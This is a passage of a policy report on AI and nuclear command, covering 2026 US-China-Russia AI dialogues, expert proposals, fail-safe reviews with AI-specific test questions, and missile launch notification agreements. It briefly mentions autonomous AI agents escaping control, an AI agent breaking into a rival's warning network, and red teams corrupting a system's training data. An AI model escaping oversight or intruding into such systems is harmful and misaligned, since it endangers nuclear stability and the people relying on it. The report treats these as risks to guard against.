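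In 2015, before governments began to argue about machine-learning models in nuclear command, the five nuclear-weapon states published a glossary of more than 200 nuclear terms, prepared by a working group that China led. Adding "human control" would be difficult because Russia objects to the term, but a glossary could print the five states' definitions side by side. A planner in Washington would learn more from seeing how Russia's definition differs than from a shared definition vague enough for both governments to accept.

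The five nuclear-weapon states also file national reports under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and first used a common format for them in 2014. On nuclear command, the 2026 American and Russian reports contain only the general promises of human involvement already quoted. Such reports could easily include answers to the third and sixth questions, on who approves and who tests, because those answers reveal little about equipment. But other governments still have no regular session for questioning the reports.

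### From Geneva to the Super Intelligence Dialogue

On 14 May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. They issued no joint statement. Afterwards, American officials said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on Chinese technology. The meeting may have helped officials learn which subjects the other side would discuss, but nobody has shown that it led to Biden and Xi's statement on human control six months later.

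At the Washington summit in September 2026, the White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

The United States and China use different names for their dialogue. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. A few days later, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. American officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general, but the term usually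 means systems far more capable than people. By that definition, the dialogue would exclude all the software now running in warning centres.

The subjects officials have mentioned are only loosely related to nuclear command. In September Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, spoke of autonomous agents that escape control and of terrorists or other non-state groups acquiring cyber and biological weapons. On 10 November he added that the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing is the most promising of these for nuclear purposes, because officials who have explained how they test a company's model and who has the power to delay its release would find it easier to explain the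 same about warning software.

The talks would benefit from officials who work on both AI and nuclear weapons. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, which also deals with nuclear weapons, so Beijing could send the same officials to talks on either subject. The Straits Times reports that Washington has no equivalent office and divides responsibility for AI among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the most prominent American voice on the dialogue, but his department has no part in nuclear command.

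By 28 November, no one had publicly confirmed that the exchange due that month had taken place. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue. After the trip, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, found no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them, and does not mention a session of the dialogue. Officials may have met without announcing it, as the P5 did in October.

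On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he said that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. These promises differ in scope. The first would cover a program that labels an object on a radar screen as a missile, if that counts as a military decision. The last would cover only the start of a major operation, so it leaves out warning and advice, as the Biden-Xi sentence does.

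No text settles which version the leaders meant. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side had explained how it would work. An oral understanding like this could still help open the next meeting, where the first question would be what each side thinks it agreed to.

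### The declaration of 19 November 2026

The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen does not mention AI. Its full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points, on reform of the United Nations, the supply of refined petroleum, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. On nuclear weapons, the leaders promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing their spread.

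The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, published *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) the day before. It listed several productive outcomes, including a commitment by all three leaders to meaningful human control over nuclear use and a senior channel on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. It advised modest expectations, and said that a commitment by the leaders with clear directives to start talks would be a significant result. The leaders made that commitment but published no directives, so nobody outside knows who will attend, when the talks will begin or whether they will cover AI.

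The phrase "strategic stability" may cause misunderstanding when the talks start. The three leaders promised to maintain strategic stability. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi separately agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Nuclear specialists normally use the phrase for a situation in which neither side would gain by striking first. Xi explained the new relationship in terms of respect, fairness and reciprocity, and then turned to trade. An American delegation could therefore arrive ready to discuss launch on warning while the Chinese delegation had prepared to discuss tariffs.

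As of late 2026, there are no announced plans to discuss AI in the nuclear channel or nuclear command in the AI channel, though either could take up the ten questions. The three-way dialogue would include Russia, which operates Perimeter, but not Britain or France. The P5 process includes all five states, and its members are already supposed to explain their doctrines, so it is probably the better place if the delegations bring officers and engineers.

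### Unofficial talks and how far their ideas travel

Academics, retired officials and company staff can discuss subjects that their governments avoid, because nothing they say commits anyone. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held such a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals shortly before the September summit.

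Sisson proposed that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. She reasoned that an autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim would struggle to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Jiang proposed explicit red lines that would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants the shared definition of human control discussed earlier.

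Governments' promises of human control cover their own weapons. Sisson and Jiang also ask governments to restrain software aimed at the other side's command network, which may be the more likely way for AI to cause a nuclear crisis. The question list above also omits such software, and could include an eleventh question about who must approve an intrusion into a rival's warning or command system. A government would probably refuse to discuss its methods, but it could say who approves intrusions.

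It is hard to tell whether any of this has influenced governments. The Straits Times reports that the dialogue's work helps inform official discussions, but that neither government has publicly endorsed its proposals. Parts of the official outcome resemble the proposals, including the incident channel and Bessent's remark about human involvement. But according to War on the Rocks, American officials had themselves suggested a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents when Bessent met China's vice premier before the summit. The red lines and the shared definition, which neither government had asked for, have not appeared in any official text. The experts' ideas seem to have made the most progress where officials already wanted something similar.

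The European Leadership Network, a think tank, ran a dialogue that dealt more directly with nuclear command. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) describes how the network commissioned surveys of the debates in Britain, China, France and Russia and discussed them at a first workshop. A second workshop brought together experts from all five nuclear-weapon states, including defence practitioners and people from companies. They played two table-top exercises about a crisis in which one side believes its adversary has put AI into its command system. Unlike the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise, these included Chinese and Russian participants.

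Saltini found that all five states see value in AI for situational awareness, early threat detection and decision support. All accept the idea of keeping a human in the loop, but it is unclear how far their interpretations overlap. She recommends an early moratorium on putting high-risk models, such as large language models, into nuclear command. There is no sign that the five have agreed to one. Sixteen months later, Su and colleagues found no governance framework devoted to AI and nuclear weapons.

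Saltini proposes that officials discuss keeping human control and leave technical subjects, such as practical ways to guarantee oversight, to unofficial groups. This division makes sense while governments are wary, because an independent engineer can speak freely about how crews come to over-trust software. But most engineers who know the real warning systems can't discuss them at unofficial meetings, so the technical talks would take place largely among people who have never seen the equipment.

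Unofficial groups could write better scenarios. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Academics from both countries could draft a fictional crisis together for the second day of an official exchange, without using any secrets.

### Objections

Critics say such talks take the place of action. In War on the Rocks, Lonergan warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself and distract from the practical benefits they should bring. The P5 process partly supports her concern. The leaders of its five members declared in January 2022 that a nuclear war cannot be won, and less than two months later Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats.

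But the objection assumes that stronger action was available. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations between Washington and Beijing allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Skipping talks also has drawbacks. Su and colleagues recount that the United States put its promise of human control over nuclear decisions into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, then removed it before the November launch because consultations with allies showed that the subject needed "much more discussion". Rivals were unlikely to be ready to sign if allies weren't.

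Lonergan also mentions a benefit that doesn't depend on goodwill. Once a state has described its normal behaviour, a departure from it can serve as a warning. If B says one year that two officers confirm every alarm and declines to repeat it the next, A has reason to suspect that the practice has changed. This works only if the answers are specific. If they are no more precise after three annual meetings than at the first, the critics are right and the officials should use their time on something else.

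A second worry is that the talks would leak useful detail. Some answers would help an attacker, especially the one about what crews fall back on, because an attacker could disable the fallback first. B could answer in general terms, such as saying that crews return to reading each sensor separately, and leave out the equipment. Questions can also reveal information. If A asks about a radar that B thought nobody had noticed, B learns what A's satellites can see. Sticking to a list agreed in advance therefore protects the side asking as much as the side answering. Answering these questions would not require sharing a model or its training data, so it would not give away the technological lead that Trump says he will not share.

 

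Delegates may also be wrong about their own systems even when no one has hidden anything from them. Su and colleagues expect some of the contractors and subcontractors that build nuclear equipment to adopt AI. An engineer could say in good faith that the warning chain contains no machine-learning software when a supplier has already put some into a component.

Mistakes of this kind look like lies. Suppose an honest delegation gets each of the ten answers wrong 5% of the time, and A can again check 20% of answers. The chance that A finds at least one false answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If the delegation is wrong 20% of the time, the chance rises to about a third. So A should not treat a single false answer as proof of deceit, and B should be able to correct an answer without penalty. A state that corrects an answer before its rival raises it also gives some evidence of honesty.

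A better remedy is for delegations to know more before they leave home. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) makes a proposal that would help. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wants military officials from the nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and their steps to reduce the risks, with independent audits to check that they follow good practice. He also suggests technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

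Kimball does not say who would receive the reports or carry out the audits, and their usefulness depends on both. Reports to a rival would amount to written answers to questions like those above. Reports to a legislature could work in the United States, where Congress already questions commanders in public, but Russia and China have no comparably independent body. No government would admit foreign auditors, because they would see far too much. Domestic auditors would give a rival little more than their government's word that they had found nothing wrong, but they could trace a supplier's component through the network and tell their own delegation whether its answer to the first question was true.

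## Reviewing one's own command system and sharing the findings

In a fail-safe review, a state searches its nuclear weapons and command system for ways a weapon could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. A domestic audit that traces one supplier's component through a warning network is a small part of such a review. The state needs no rival's agreement and can keep the results to itself. Only the United States has publicly announced fail-safe reviews, in 1990–1992 and 2022–2024.

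Engineers call a device fail-safe if it does no harm when it breaks. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, traces the term's nuclear use to a 1958 US Air Force memorandum. Under the memorandum's plan, bombers could take off on an alarm but would not continue to their targets unless a further order reached them.

### How a review works

The American reviews, and the talks about them since, suggest a procedure like this:

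1. A leader or legislature orders the review. The reviewers will need help from armed services and laboratories that don't answer to one another, so the order has to come from above all of them.
2. The government appoints people who know the system but no longer run it, such as retired commanders and weapons scientists. Serving staff concentrate on their own part and may miss faults where two parts meet. American specialists call this rule "no double-hatting", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026).
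3. The reviewers get access to secrets. In return, they promise staff that nobody will punish them for admitting a weakness and that the admission will stay classified.
4. They settle the scope: weapons, warning sensors, communications, cyber defences, personnel, suppliers and now AI.
5. They hear outside experts, run scenarios in which several things go wrong together, and set up red teams, which play the attacker. They record dissenting opinions.
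6. They send a classified report to the leadership and brief the legislature, if it has a role.
7. The armed services make the changes and somebody checks. After the first American review this took several years and two presidencies.

There is some disagreement about the fourth step. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–India Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), Americans at a workshop in New Delhi said that a fail-safe review is independent of nuclear doctrine. However, Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, counts a no-first-use policy and limits on the president's sole authority among possible fail-safe measures. Armed forces will find a review that excludes doctrine easier to accept because it leaves strategy alone, but it could miss the most serious problem, since launch on warning leaves little time to catch a mistake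 even when every component works.

### The review of 1990–1992

Senator Sam Nunn urged the administration of George H. W. Bush to hold the first review, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chartered a federal advisory committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador. Only a redacted version of its report is public. Nunn later co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns for more such reviews. Its *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) sets out the unclassified parts of the report.

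Cheney asked whether the command system could stop anyone from using a weapon without authority and still carry out an authorised order promptly and reliably. These requirements conflict, because a lock that stops a rogue crew can also delay a lawful order. In particular, the committee considered coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea and mechanisms for destroying a weapon after its launch.

The coded locks are the only specific change that outsiders can trace from the committee's work into practice. The 1994 Nuclear Posture Review and a 1995 Pentagon statement to Congress both mentioned plans to add them to ballistic missile submarines, and the Navy apparently finished installing them in 1996 or 1997. The film *Crimson Tide*, in which a submarine's captain and his deputy clash over whether a launch order is valid, ends with a note that the US government was taking steps to prevent such a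 scenario. According to Andreasen, those steps came from Kirkpatrick's committee.

He counts more than 50 steps, but the public can't tell what most of them were. One official statement indicates that the Pentagon clarified its procedures for Emergency Action Messages, which carry launch orders. There is hardly any information on what became of the destruct devices. An enemy who learned to trigger them could disarm missiles in flight, which would be a good reason to hesitate about using them.

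The committee also suggested steps to take with Russia, including a lexicon of command-and-control terms, an overview of each side's command structure and timely warning of launches. A paragraph on China is still entirely classified. At least four of the committee's ideas for reducing risk also appear in a Pentagon paper from November 1991, when the committee was still at work. Either the committee or the Pentagon may have borrowed them from the other.

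### The review that ended in 2024

Congress ordered the second review in the defence authorization act for 2022, which called for an independent study of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear systems, conducted much like Kirkpatrick's. The Pentagon specified that it would cover weapons, NC3, and warning and attack assessment systems. The reviewers finished in 2024, and AI was among the threats they examined.

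The report's conclusions, its recommendations and the record of what the Pentagon has done about them remain secret. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet received a briefing, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* states that it had. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is more likely to know, because it worked with Congress on the mandate. Berghofer also found no public statement by the Trump administration about acting on the findings.

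The Biden administration could have released a redacted report, as its predecessors had. It decided against this because other governments might then think that a review counted only if they published something too, and might choose not to hold one. This is a reasonable worry about secretive governments, but the decision leaves the redacted 1992 report as the best guide to organising a review, and that report does not discuss AI. It is also impossible to tell whether the policy is working, since any government it persuaded to hold a review would presumably keep it secret.

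### What to ask about AI

AI has changed a lot since 2024, and participants in the 2026 talks with Pakistan suggested that Washington might update only the AI part of its review, which they called a modular review. No government has published its questions about AI, so the questions in the table are suggestions.

| Risk | What reviewers could ask | How they could test the answer |
|---|---|---|
| False warnings | What does the software report when it meets something that was not in its training data? | Replay old false alarms and invented scenes, and compare its output with the crew's judgement |
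| Corrupted data | Who could alter what the software learns from or receives, and would anyone notice? | Have a red team alter the data in a copy of the system |
| Software updates | Who approves a new version, and how quickly can crews go back to the old one? | Run both versions on the same recordings |
| Dependence on vendors | Does one supplier's code sit in several parts of the chain? Could the state repair it without the supplier? | Trace each component through contracts and through the code itself |
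| Loss of manual skill | Can the crew judge a warning without the software? | Switch the software off during a drill, without telling the crew beforehand |

Frequent updates make AI hard to assess in a review held only once in thirty years. A supplier might replace a model three months after reviewers approve it, so reviewers should spend more time on how the armed forces test and accept new versions than on the version in use during the review.

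Loss of skill is the hardest problem to notice from inside. A crew that has relied on good software for years may wrongly believe they could manage without it, and a commander has little reason to run a drill that might embarrass the unit. Retired officers who remember working without the software would be useful to a review, though there will be fewer of them every year.

The Federation of American Scientists also lists exploitable software vulnerabilities and hallucinations, meaning false statements that a generative model presents as fact. Hallucinations matter more when staff use AI to summarise intelligence for a leader than when AI filters radar data. A review limited to the formal nuclear command system would miss hallucinations in those summaries.

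### From a finding to a fix

Suppose state B has a satellite warning centre and a radar centre, run by different services, and treats agreement between them as confirmation of a launch. Each centre's software reports a false missile about once in 1,000 hours, or roughly nine times a year. If the faults are independent, both centres will be wrong in the same hour about once in a million hours, or once in 114 years, which B's leaders find acceptable.

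1. The reviewers trace the software's suppliers. The two centres bought from different firms, but both firms use the same component to discard faulty readings. Neither service knew, because each had checked only its own contract.
2. A radar engineer, who has a promise that she won't be punished, mentions that the component has behaved oddly since an update.
3. A red team feeds a wrong time signal into copies of both systems, and both display a missile.
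4. The reviewers estimate that the component causes 5% of the satellite centre's false alarms and that the radar centre reports the same ones. The chance of false agreement in any hour is therefore 0.001 × 0.05, plus about 0.000001 for pure coincidence, or 0.000051. That is once in about 2.2 years.
5. They recommend that crews stop treating agreement as confirmation until an officer has looked at the raw radar returns. This can begin the same day. The radar service then replaces the component, and both services agree to test every future update on the two systems together.
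6. A year later, someone who had no part in the fix repeats the test. If the new radar software still repeats a tenth of the shared faults, false agreement will occur about once in 19 years. That is much better than 2.2, but a long way from 114, so the reviewers keep the recommendation open.

Both centres could have passed every test of their own software because the fault lay between them. No one responsible for only one centre would have been looking for it.

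### Four levels of sharing

B could now tell its rival A nothing, everything or something in between.

| What B shares | What it reassures A about | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| That a review took place | Someone has looked, though A can't tell how hard | Almost nothing |
| The terms: who reviewed what, and with what powers | Whether the reviewers were independent and whether AI was in scope | A hint of what worries B |
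| Lessons on method | B knows how to look for such faults, and A can look for its own | Little, unless the test also shows how to fool the software |
| Findings | B had a real fault and repaired it | Weaknesses, which are most dangerous if still unrepaired |

In the example, B could announce the review, say publicly that it covered suppliers of warning software, advise A to test all its sensors by feeding them the same bad clock signal at once, or admit to the shared component. The advice is probably the best trade-off. A could run the test at home and repair its own systems, which would make it less likely to mistake a fault for an attack by B. A might guess that B had found such a fault, but would not learn where. B should finish its own repair before giving the advice, because an attacker could also learn from it what to try.

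Governments have already done some of this. The United States has announced both its reviews and published the legal terms of the second. France's public defence code sets out part of its system of government control over the nuclear deterrent, including the separation between the people responsible for security and those who would carry out an order. French officials also report to parliament on this system. Berghofer takes this as proof that a state can describe its safeguards without giving away secrets.

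Publishing findings is rarer, but in November 2014 the Pentagon released a review of the American nuclear enterprise that Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel had ordered after a string of Air Force and Navy scandals (Dodge, 2014, *The Independent Review of the Nuclear Mission*). The scandals were already public, so releasing the review did less damage than revealing an undiscovered technical flaw would have.

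Allies share the most about their command systems. British officials told a meeting in London that the United States independently reviews Britain's fail-safe arrangements every year under a 1958 defence agreement, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025). One government can therefore inspect another's safeguards if the two have cooperated on nuclear weapons for decades, but a rival would not get such access.

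### Permissive action links as a precedent

States can also share their fixes for the problems they find. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American weapons in Europe. American officials then discussed the idea publicly, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt it. The principle was safe to share because knowing that a weapon has a lock doesn't give an enemy the code.

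Sharing the hardware is harder. Kirkpatrick's committee proposed transferring selected safety, security and control technologies to other states case by case. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its arsenal but reportedly withheld the weapon locks, and Pakistani officials reportedly worried that American equipment might contain a hidden switch.

That worry would be worse with AI, because engineers can take a lock apart but can't yet examine a learned model well enough to rule out hidden behaviour. A state should therefore not expect a rival to install its warning software, however good it is. It could instead share a test procedure, or the rule that no update goes into service until both sensor chains have passed a joint trial, which would be equivalent to sharing the lock's principle. The rival would then write its own software, which it would trust.

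### The campaign for reviews elsewhere

Nunn first proposed in March 2020 that all nuclear-armed states hold reviews, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. Since 2024 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and two networks of former officials and experts, one from the Asia-Pacific and one from Europe, have held workshops with participants from China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain. The organizers list no workshops with Russia, Israel or North Korea. Both sides agree on the wording of the published summaries, so these probably understate the disagreements.

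The governments' responses differ:

- British officials opposed an American-style independent review at the London meeting in October 2024. They argued that Britain has one weapon system, which a standing in-house body reviews continuously. They conceded that outsiders could in theory "review the reviewers", and were cautiously interested in more openness, since ministers can't discuss the arrangements even with Parliament.
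- French officials tend to refuse the term "fail-safe" and regard their own system as specific to France.
- Indian participants saw value in independent reviews, but said that India's no-first-use policy lets it keep warheads apart from missiles, which lowers the daily risk. In September 2026 the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe in the Asia-Pacific* listed an article by Sanjay Mahindru on what an Indian review mechanism might look like.
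- Pakistani participants pointed to existing safeguards and internal scrutiny. The talks with them became semi-official in May 2026, with serving officials taking part alongside experts. Only a few people in Pakistan see risks across the whole nuclear system from day to day, which is an argument for a review there.
- China has let its officials take part in two meetings in Beijing but has announced no review, which fits its general reluctance to disclose details of its forces.

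Much of the first Beijing meeting, in October 2024, was about language. "Fail-safe" doesn't translate easily into Chinese, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) lists four possible translations. One means managing the consequences of a nuclear weapons accident, but a fail-safe review is meant to prevent such failures. Another means safeguarding against unintentional nuclear use, which is much closer to the intended meaning. Participants thought a term from Chinese military usage would persuade leaders better than an academic one.

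Nunn and the former energy secretary Ernest Moniz led the American delegation to the second meeting, in October 2025. They also met officials at the foreign ministry and the Communist Party's International Department. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) describes a plan that included a joint statement by the two governments or the P5, an invitation for Americans to a 2026 arms control forum hosted by China's defence ministry, and a third meeting around October 2026. Participants also suggested that whichever country had the better relationship with another nuclear-armed state should raise the subject with that state. China would be the natural choice to approach Pakistan, and perhaps North Korea.

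On 13 February 2026, during the Munich Security Conference, the networks issued a joint statement with the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Grandview Institution, the Chinese host of the Beijing meetings. Its 75 signatories included a former commander of India's nuclear forces, a former Pakistani army chief and the Grandview Institution's president. The statement, reproduced in the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), calls on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards, which "could include" internal reviews. A 2023 statement from the group had called for the reviews outright. The softer wording may reflect what the organisers had heard in London and Paris.

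The signatories also asked the P5 for a joint statement connected with the spring's Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, which became the third in a row to end without agreement (Alvira, 2026, *Memo from New York*). Only the US government has so far publicly accepted the idea of an independent review, and it did so before the workshops began.

### Whether a secret review can reassure anyone

Pakistani participants raised the main objection at their first workshop. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) reports that they asked how a state could prove it had completed a review if all the results were secret. They thought only bilateral or multilateral arrangements could make such measures credible. The Americans replied that each government may decide what to share, which is true but doesn't answer the question.

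The objection is right about reassurance. A state can announce a review insincerely, just as it can deny automated launch insincerely, so a rival learns very little from the announcement. It might even cause alarm. Cheney's terms covered the reliable execution of launch orders as well as safeguards against unauthorised use, and a suspicious planner could conclude that the other side was reviewing its ability to fight.

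A review has benefits besides reassurance. In the example, B's centres would have falsely agreed on an attack every couple of years, putting A's cities at risk each time. The repair makes A safer even if A never hears of it. B can also make the repair without negotiations or better relations, both of which are hard to achieve in 2026. A secret review is therefore worth holding, even though on its own it does little to build confidence.

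More worryingly, secrecy also hides neglect. A government can commission an excellent review and then do nothing about it, and neither its rivals nor its own citizens will know. In the United States, Congress can ask in closed session what has been done about each recommendation. Where no legislature has that power, the leader who ordered the review would have to appoint someone to check and report back.

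Reviews could still lead to reassurance later, both by preparing delegates for expert talks and by revealing weaknesses that states have in common. Participants in the Pakistan talks hoped that states that separately discovered the same weakness might cooperate on it. American experts gave the example of cyber interference with nuclear systems, which could prompt states to agree not to attack such systems. But one government would first have to tell another that it had found the weakness in its own forces.

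## Notifying launches, false alarms and AI incidents

States already tell rivals when and where to expect test launches of long-range missiles, because a missile on a test flight looks much like an attacking one for its first few minutes. These notices are the nearest thing to a working model for reporting software faults in nuclear forces, but they have also failed in ways that AI incident notices would have to avoid.

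### What a launch notice contains

| Agreement | What a state must report | When | Still operating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | Unexplained nuclear incidents, unidentified objects on warning systems, interference with those systems, launches towards the other side | Immediately, or in advance for launches | It has no end date, and neither side has announced leaving it |
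| US-Soviet launch agreement, 1988 | Every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | At least 24 hours ahead | Yes, apparently |
| US-Soviet exercise agreement, 1989 | One major strategic exercise with heavy bombers a year | At least 14 days ahead | Yes, apparently |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets | Before launch | Yes, with uneven compliance |
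| India-Pakistan launch agreement, 2005 | Flight tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | At least three days before a five-day window | Yes, with complaints from both sides |
| India-Pakistan accidents agreement, 2007 | Accidents involving nuclear weapons | Immediately | Unclear |
| China-Russia agreement, 2009 | Space launches, and longer-range ballistic missiles flying roughly towards the other side | At least 24 hours ahead | Yes, until 16 December 2030 |

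Under the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1988), a country that intends to launch a missile tells the other the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. For a submarine launch, it need only give the launch area as a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which keeps the submarine hidden. The notice goes through the two governments' nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange messages around the clock. It stays valid for four days, so a short delay doesn't require a second notice.

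A warning crew can then compare its sensor data with the notice. If a missile rises from the named area on one of the four days and heads for the named impact area, the crew has good reason to think it is the test. If it heads somewhere else, the notice gives them no reason to think so. Even when the flight matches the notice, the crew can't tell what the missile carries.

Governments keep most information about compliance confidential, so the evidence that the 1988 agreement still works is indirect. In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a study of launch notices, Alberque, Pomper and Santoro (2026) found no reported disruption since the agreement began. Russia says it kept sending notices after it stopped implementing New START, and since that treaty expired, neither government has accused the other of stopping. Russia also notified the United States before firing an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine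 in November 2024. Analysts generally class the Oreshnik as intermediate-range, which would put it outside the agreement, so Moscow probably went beyond what the agreement required because it didn't want Washington to misread the launch.

Russia wanted a similar arrangement with China because most Chinese tests of intercontinental missiles fly north or northeast, towards Russia. The 2009 agreement covers ballistic missiles with a range of more than 2,000 km launched in specified directions. The notifying side must also confirm the launch within 48 hours afterwards. Separate rules apply to salvos, and launches less than five minutes apart count as simultaneous. After the first five years, each side could leave two launches a year unannounced. This lets a government hide a sensitive test, but it also means that an unannounced launch isn't necessarily a violation. TASS's *Russia's lower house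 extends ballistic missile launch notification deal with China* reports the extension to 2030.

A longer notice window increases the number of days on which an attack from the test range could coincide with an announced test. If a state announces ten tests a year and the windows never overlap, four-day windows like those of 1988 would cover 40 days of the year, or 11%. The 14-day windows in Chinese and Russian notices would cover 140 days, or 38%.

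India and Pakistan rely more on keeping missile tests away from the border than on giving each other detailed notice. The *Agreement Between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, the signed text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, includes a standard form with blanks only for the two governments and the first and last days of the test window. The sender doesn't name the missile or the launch site, but the form confirms that the test will obey fixed limits. These keep the launch site and flight path at least 40 km from the border and the Line of Control in Kashmir, and the impact area at least 75 km away. If an Indian radar crew sees a Pakistani missile about to cross the border, it therefore knows that either the missile is not the announced test or the test has gone wrong.

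The Hague Code is a voluntary commitment that 145 states have joined, but China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have not. Members should send launch notices giving the general class of missile and the launch window, area and direction, and report each year on the previous year's launches. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States sent none. The United States started in 2010, partly to bring Russia back.

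### What the 1971 agreement already covers

The 1971 accidents agreement covers unplanned events, which are closer to a software fault. Each side promises to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promises to report unidentified objects that its missile-warning system detects and signs of interference with that system. France and Britain signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union in 1976 and 1977, without the duty to announce launches.

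These words apply whatever software is involved, so they would cover much of what people fear from AI in early warning. If an AI agent, a program that chooses its own series of actions to pursue a goal, broke into a Russian warning network and Moscow noticed, Moscow would arguably already have to tell Washington about the interference.

But the word "unidentified" is a problem because recognition software is designed to label whatever the sensors detect. Once it has, a government can argue that nothing remained unidentified. Moscow could have argued this about the false alarm of September 1983, because its computer had labelled the reflections as missiles.

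The duty to report interference also falls on the state that suffers it, which may not want to admit that its warning system is vulnerable. A government whose program had strayed into the other side's network would know more about what happened, but the 1971 agreement does not clearly require it to report the incident. Each state also decides for itself whether an event is dangerous enough to report.

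Without a new treaty, Washington and Moscow could record a shared understanding that "unidentified objects" includes false tracks created by software. Reporting their own stray programs would require a new promise. Neither step would help with China, which has no such agreement with the United States.

Under an agreement signed on 21 February 2007, India and Pakistan must each tell the other immediately about an accident involving its own nuclear weapons that could spread radiation or start a nuclear war. Because the agreement covers accidents involving the weapons themselves, it probably would not apply to a false alarm in a warning centre while all warheads were safely in storage.

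### The rocket of 1995

In January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket after notifying the Russian Foreign Ministry under the established procedure. The notice never reached the Defence Ministry or the warning system's crews, and nobody has publicly explained why. When the rocket appeared on their screens, Russian officers took it for a missile from an American submarine.

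*Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert. For several minutes he and his commanders considered whether to activate the "nuclear briefcases", the portable sets that connect Russian leaders to the launch system. How close they came to using them is uncertain, but with the launch notice they would not have had to consider it.

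Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the warning would have arrived if Norway's procedure had included the Russian risk reduction centre, which is part of the Defence Ministry. That is plausible but not certain, since nobody knows where the notice stopped, and a message can be held up in a defence ministry too. A read-back, in which the warning crew itself repeats the date and launch area to the sender, would be more reliable. If none had come, the Norwegians could have postponed the launch and asked why. The India-Pakistan agreement has the same weakness as the Norwegian procedure, because its notices travel through foreign ministries and embassies.

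### The missile of 2022

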